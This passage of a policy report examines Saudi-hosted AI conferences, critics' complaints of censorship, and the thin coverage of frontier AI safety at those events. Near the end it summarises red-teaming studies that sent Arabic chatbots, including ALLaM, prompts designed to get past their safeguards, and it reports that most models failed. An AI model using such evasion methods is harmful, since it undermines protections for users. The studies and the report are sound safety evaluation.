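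Al-Hathloul believes that UN officials gave in to Saudi pressure, and ALQST says the secretariat confirmed that someone had pressed for the deletion. The UN denies acting on the advice of any host government. The evidence of pressure is better in a related incident. UN officials told Shea that the host government had asked them to revoke her conference badge because of a video that Human Rights Watch had posted about Mohammad al-Ghamdi, the retired teacher. The UN did not deny receiving this request, and it let her keep the badge. So the government probably tried to have a critic excluded, but it is uncertain whether it also caused the deletion.

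Leaflets about al-Otaibi and Neth Nahara, a woman Angola had jailed over comments on TikTok, were removed from Amnesty International's stand. Human Rights Watch says UN secretariat staff confiscated them, so the complaint is at least as much against the UN as against Saudi Arabia. Bissan Fakih, an Amnesty campaigner, said the UN's rules also prevented her from saying that human rights had deteriorated under the crown prince, because that would single someone out.

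Intruders twice broke into the video link of another session, on free expression in Africa and the Middle East, and showed pornography. A panellist said this happened after someone mentioned the case of a journalist, apparently Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018. The UN called the interruption "momentary", but the panellist said the organisers had to end the session. Nobody has identified the intruders. The timing is suspicious but proves little, because open online meetings attract this kind of vandalism and at least one other session had a smaller interruption.

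The Saudi authorities would not comment to Computer Weekly, and the communications ministry did not respond to the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

#### What engagement achieved

The UN argued in its defence that a global agreement on digital governance based on human rights requires dialogue "with all countries". Events in Riyadh gave this some support, since campaigners used the forum in ways that a full boycott would have prevented. Many attended, held meetings about repression and called for political freedom. Some said it was their first time in the kingdom for a decade. Al-Hathloul said the forum had let her speak there for the first time since 2018, though only through a screen.

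The gains were limited, though. Most of the critics who spoke were visitors or joined by video link, and there is no sign that Saudis living in the kingdom could criticise the government as freely. The secretariat then cut the most pointed testimony from the public record. This limited openness also depended on the UN, whose staff could turn down the request to remove Shea. GAIN has no such intermediary, so the case for critics attending IGF 2024 does not easily apply to it.

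### Miami and "sportswashing"

In February 2025 Human Rights Watch and four other groups criticised a conference in Miami organised by the FII Institute, whose founding partner is the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. They asked guests to take account of abuses linked to the fund and to speak out publicly about Saudi violations, but did not ask them to stay away. Freedom Forward, an American campaign group, had taken a harder line on the institute's main conference in Riyadh. Its *Business leaders urged to boycott Saudi Davos for dictators* (2021) says that the group and ten other organisations wrote to more than 30 companies, including Goldman Sachs, Samsung and Uber, urging them to pull out.

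The critics had a more direct case against the Miami conference than against GAIN, because they accused the fund itself of taking part in abuses. According to DAWN, one of the five groups, the fund supplied the planes that carried Khashoggi's killers to Istanbul and was involved in the seizure of about 20 Saudi companies. Nobody has documented anything comparable about SDAIA. But the fund owns HUMAIN, a partner of the next GAIN, so some of this criticism could apply to GAIN too.

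The crown prince gave the bluntest official reply to such charges in a Fox News interview in September 2023, when he said he did not care about the word "sportswashing" and would carry on doing it if it raised the country's GDP by 1%. He was describing an economic motive, which is also the best alternative explanation for GAIN, though people often quote the remark as a confession. His answer suggests that accusations of image laundering alone will not persuade him to stop.

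### Whether such events improve a state's image

No study seems to have tested whether an AI conference changes what people think of its host. The nearest evidence concerns the 2022 football World Cup in Qatar. Before the tournament, Gerschewski, Giebler and colleagues ran a survey experiment with more than 14,000 people in eight European countries to test how different ways of presenting the event affected opinions of Qatar (*The limits of sportswashing*, 2024). Critical reporting weakened the benefit to the host, according to a press release on the study (idw, *Critical reporting weakens the effect of "sportswashing"*, 2024).

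A second team, led by Christian Gläßel, surveyed 2,000 people in Germany before and after the World Cup. The Hertie School, where Gläßel worked, reports that the team found no significant change in attitudes towards Qatar. According to a summary of the published version by PoliSciData, a political science website, such events may win sympathy in some places and provoke a backlash in democracies. Hosting can also attract scrutiny. According to the Journal of Democracy, Qatar's successful bid led newspapers and rights groups to investigate its treatment of migrant workers, and their findings reached people who had known little about the subject.

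IGF 2024 probably had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The forum gave campaigners a reason to publicise Saudi prisoners, and the deleted recording attracted its own coverage. Among people who follow internet policy, the event may well have drawn more attention to Saudi abuses than it diverted.

Most people abroad have never heard of GAIN, so it can hardly have changed foreign public opinion. But it has also attracted very little criticism, whereas critical coverage seemed to limit the benefit to Qatar. If GAIN improves the kingdom's reputation at all, it probably does so among the executives, officials and researchers who attend. Their opinions could matter a great deal for investment and policy, but no survey has measured them.

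### The UNESCO forum of 2026

The UNESCO forum in September 2026 fits the definition of AI-washing better than GAIN does. It was entirely about the ethics of AI, and a UN agency co-hosted it with the Saudi state. Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said at the opening that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI, and called for more equal participation in it. SDAIA's president said countries should make governance "inclusive, accountable and people centered", according to Xinhua.

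Saudi officials spoke openly about the prestige of hosting the UNESCO forum. The culture minister, Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan, said that hosting it reflected the kingdom's advanced international position in supporting dialogue on new technologies (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia's Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*, 2026). ICAIRE, a Saudi centre for AI research and ethics, gave the same message (Hassan, *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*, 2026). These statements are good evidence that the government values the reputation such events bring, but they don't show that it wanted the forum to distract from its prisons. Officials in most countries would say something similar about hosting a UN conference.

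UNESCO's work with Saudi Arabia had drawn protests before. By March 2020 Freedom Forward was running a petition titled "UNESCO: Stop Working With Saudi Spies", as its *Hundreds of organizations boycott Saudi dictator's #G20 summit* (2020) shows. A news search for rights groups' criticism of the 2026 forum found only official statements and routine coverage. As with GAIN, the search could have missed a short statement, but probably not a large campaign. The UNESCO forum is newer and less well known than the internet forum, and campaigners were also dealing with a regional war and the blocking of their accounts inside Saudi Arabia.

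## How far the summits deal with frontier AI safety

The published agendas of GAIN 2024 and the 2026 UNESCO forum cover AI ethics extensively but contain very little on frontier AI safety, which deals with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. This criticism comes from reading the agendas, not from the rights groups that object to Saudi surveillance or image-making.

### Ethics and frontier safety

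AI ethics, as SDAIA and UNESCO use the term, is mostly about bias, privacy and transparency. A bank's model that turns down good loan applicants because of biased training data is a typical ethics problem. Frontier safety is about the harm the most capable models could do if people misused them or lost control of them. A model that could break into a hospital's network for someone with no hacking skills would be dangerous even if it treated every user fairly.

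Frontier AI safety also calls for different remedies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* sets out nine practices for developers, starting with "responsible capability scaling", a way of managing risk as a company's models become more powerful. A conference that took frontier safety seriously would probably discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on development, incident reporting or loss of control.

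In February 2026 a panel discussed the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. When asked what had changed since 2025, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of AI agents that can work on their own for long periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

### GAIN 2024

SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, built the 2024 agenda around three words, "Now", "Next" and "Never". "Never" sounds closest to frontier safety. Alhamawi (2024), in *Ethics first, then AI*, quotes him as saying that it concerned "where AI has to stop" and that the summit would discuss it "big time". But the policies Alghamdi went on to describe dealt with data sharing, children's data and the ethical use of generative AI, not limits on developing dangerous models. The organisers' preview, PR Newswire's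 *Saudi Arabia's landmark Global AI Summit to address harnessing AI* (2024), also promised discussion of national security and information security, without specifying which threats.

The opening ceremony presented a hopeful vision of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Many researchers worry about losing control of such systems. In the remarks Traffic Technology Today quoted, Alghamdi acknowledged unspecified "challenges" but said he remained optimistic and recommended collaboration.

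Governance took up much of the second day. Antony Cook, a deputy general counsel at Microsoft, gave a keynote on responsible AI and access to the technology. Executives from IBM and Huawei then discussed a global code of AI governance on a panel. The organisers' summary, PR Newswire's *Global Dialogue on AI-Led Innovation, Governance, and Impact on Humanity* (2024), reports calls for transparency, ethical use and sustainability, but does not mention testing models or limiting their development.

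On the same day, SDAIA and ICESCO, an educational and scientific organisation of Muslim countries, unveiled the Riyadh Charter for Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World. (The Riyadh AI Declaration, issued three months later at IGF 2024, is a separate document.) The organisers described the charter as a framework for developing AI in line with Islamic values. They mentioned no severe risks in their short description, though the full text may cover them. SDAIA also published draft guidelines on deepfakes, which are a serious form of misuse but do not require a frontier model.

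The third day of the 2024 summit began with a session on explainable AI, which helps people interpret a model's predictions. This is somewhat relevant to frontier safety, because people can control a system more easily if they understand how it reaches its decisions. But PR Newswire's *Global AI Summit 2024 continued to transform data and AI landscape* (2024) describes the session only as covering technical foundations, with speakers from the Alan Turing Institute, Thales and Cognizant.

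The most relevant item was an agreement between SDAIA and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to Zawya, they planned to improve the monitoring of AI incidents in the Middle East and to track data in Arabic. Such monitoring could help governments notice patterns of harm, but it is much weaker than a rule requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour by their own models.

The commercial agreements were mostly about building and selling more AI. Nvidia and SDAIA planned one of the region's largest high-performance computing centres. Microsoft agreed to offer ALLaM, SDAIA's Arabic language model, on its cloud service, and IBM was to help host it on the Saudi government's cloud. The announcements do not mention safety tests as a condition of any deal.

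The press releases and news reports, however, describe only about a dozen of the 150 sessions SDAIA promised. Organisers also choose what to publicise, and a deal with Nvidia is more newsworthy than a technical workshop on model testing. Some of the other sessions may well have covered dangerous capabilities or loss of control. But if frontier safety had been a main theme, the organisers would probably have mentioned it in at least one of the four press releases.

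### The UNESCO forum of 2026

Speakers at the opening of the UNESCO forum came closer to discussing frontier AI safety. Alghamdi said concerns about the rapid development of advanced AI required enforceable policies and effective tools for managing risk, according to Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026). Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said the forum was meeting amid growing concern about AI safety and oversight of its increasing capabilities.

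The announced themes were more traditional. Delegates were to review countries' progress in applying UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, along with a method for measuring how ready each country is to adopt AI responsibly. Ajel News' *Global focus on UNESCO AI ethics forum set for Riyadh in 2026* (2026) also lists funding and accountability in government services. The Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026) listed safety as a theme beside privacy, bias and the digital divide, but at such events "safety" can refer to the reliability of a benefits system as easily as to a model's refusal to help build a weapon.

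The forum had more than 30 sessions and workshops. The UN's *Session Program* (2026) lists only a single block on the last morning, without session titles, so it does not show whether any of them dealt with frontier risks in detail.

Saudi Arabia is less to blame for the forum's agenda than for GAIN's. The forum exists to help UNESCO's members carry out the 2021 recommendation, and the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Thailand hosted it earlier, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SDAIA took over an existing ethics conference but could choose GAIN's programme freely.

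A UN meeting can still give frontier risks more prominence. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva that July, Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations.

### The summits that began at Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park. Saudi Arabia was among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from the most capable models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it also joined a ministers' statement that dealt with thresholds for severe risks. The Saudi government had therefore acknowledged these dangers twice before GAIN opened that September, so unfamiliarity with the subject is a weaker excuse for the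 summit's publicity having barely mentioned them.

The Bletchley series also produced the International AI Safety Report, and an SDAIA official sat on the panel of national representatives that advised its writers. The report's *Second key update* (2025), which appears on an Australian government website, found that 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks in 2025 but put them into practice unevenly.

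By February 2026, when India hosted the series in New Delhi as the AI Impact Summit, the agenda had become much broader, but frontier safety still had a clear place in it. One session discussed an international centre for responding to AI incidents. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, OECD head Mathias Cormann described work on a common format for incident reports at the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy. These were proposals and voluntary schemes, and neither the New Delhi summit nor the Riyadh one imposed binding limits on developers. The New Delhi summit differed mainly in giving frontier safety more attention.

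At the same summit, Alghamdi announced that Saudi Arabia had joined the Global Partnership, according to Indiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom’s rise in global AI governance bodies*. That could be more useful than signing another declaration. SDAIA also has an earlier agreement with the OECD on incident monitoring, so it is now well placed to help design the common format and contribute reports in Arabic.

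### SDAIA's risk framework

SDAIA's most substantial work on these risks is its 2026 National AI Risk Management Framework, which covers every public and private organisation in the kingdom. *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, lists seven categories of risk, including cyberattacks, loss of human control and harm from several systems acting together. It tells organisations to decide formally whether to launch, limit or stop a system, and to set up procedures for reporting and investigating incidents.

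The framework goes well beyond the usual ethics principles, but it is not a frontier safety regime. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework*, an entry in a database of technology rules, classes it as a "testing requirement". The law firm Gowling WLG says the framework sets no model-testing rules, and its account is much more detailed and probably more reliable. Saudi Arabia also has no AI-specific law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored the framework.

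The scoring method suits everyday risks better than rare disasters. An organisation rates a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two scores. A catastrophe with less than a 1% chance of happening in a year scores 1 × 4 = 4 out of 16, which counts as medium. In the framework's worked example, a government agency uses a language model to help draft internal reports, and all eight risks it identifies are also medium. A catastrophe reaches the top band only if its chance is at least 50% a year. Much of frontier safety concerns disasters that are unlikely in any given year but terrible if they happen, and this method could easily rank them below routine problems.

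### SDAIA's and HUMAIN's models

A frontier safety policy is a developer's public plan for keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. The American research group METR introduced the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with such a policy in March 2025. HUMAIN was founded two months later, so it could not have been on that list. Simple searches since then have found no such policy from HUMAIN, but they could have missed one on the company's own website. SDAIA's nearest equivalent seems to be the national framework, which is written for organisations in general.

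In the UAE, by comparison, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 is on METR's list. It also launched a public leaderboard that rates models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to a company announcement carried by PR Newswire. A Gulf company with ties to its government can evidently publish this kind of work.

Saudi work on AI safety is mostly about whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. SDAIA's technical paper *ALLaM* (2024) reports "comprehensive safety training" but tells developers who use the model to carry out their own thorough safety evaluations. HUMAIN later built its chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, on a version of ALLaM. In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025) gave the chatbot 23 prompts five times each, including some designed to get round its safeguards, and had three other AI models grade the answers. The paper concluded that ALLaM was robust and ready for use,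 but such a small test is weak evidence of safety.

*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 801 Arabic prompts and human graders. Most of the seven models tested, including ALLaM and older American models, failed to defend against half of the unsafe prompts. Automated graders also did poorly compared with people, which is a reason to be cautious about Nacar's scores. Neither paper was designed to measure whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself, which is the kind of ability frontier evaluations test.

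### The Saudi replies

Alghamdi's slogan in 2024 was "Ethics first, then AI". Taken literally, it would make development wait for ethics, which is stricter than anything agreed at the Bletchley summits. In practice, SDAIA signed computing deals and published ethics guidance at the same event. The head of its national AI centre told Alhamawi that developers should build ethics into a system from the start, which is more workable. That principle could include testing for dangerous capabilities, but an AI system can meet high standards on privacy and bias without anyone testing what an attacker could do with it.

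At the UNESCO forum in 2026, Alghamdi called on countries to "turn shared principles into action", according to Xinhua. That is a fair answer to people who think AI conferences produce only words, and the national framework gives it some substance. His point that policies should fit national priorities makes sense for many ethical questions, such as what children may see online, because countries reasonably differ on them. It works less well for frontier risks, because a model that one country releases without proper tests can help criminals attack hospitals in another. The countries that build or host such models therefore need some common minimum standards.

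The best defence of GAIN is probably that it is a trade fair, where most visitors want to buy, sell or invest in AI and nobody expects negotiations over limits on the most powerful models. Saudi Arabia has also mainly bought its technology from other countries. But SDAIA promised a discussion of where AI has to stop, and the kingdom is moving closer to the frontier. In July 2026 HUMAIN agreed to provide computing for the Canadian developer Cohere's "next generation of frontier AI models", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). In September it announced humain-m3, an Arabic model that it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax and also described as "frontier" (TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026)).

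The label may be partly marketing, and a model that leads only in Arabic might pose no new danger. Even so, customers as well as developers can influence safety. Before accepting a model, HUMAIN could require a supplier like MiniMax to publish tests for dangerous capabilities, and a summit with many government buyers would be a good place to agree on such terms.
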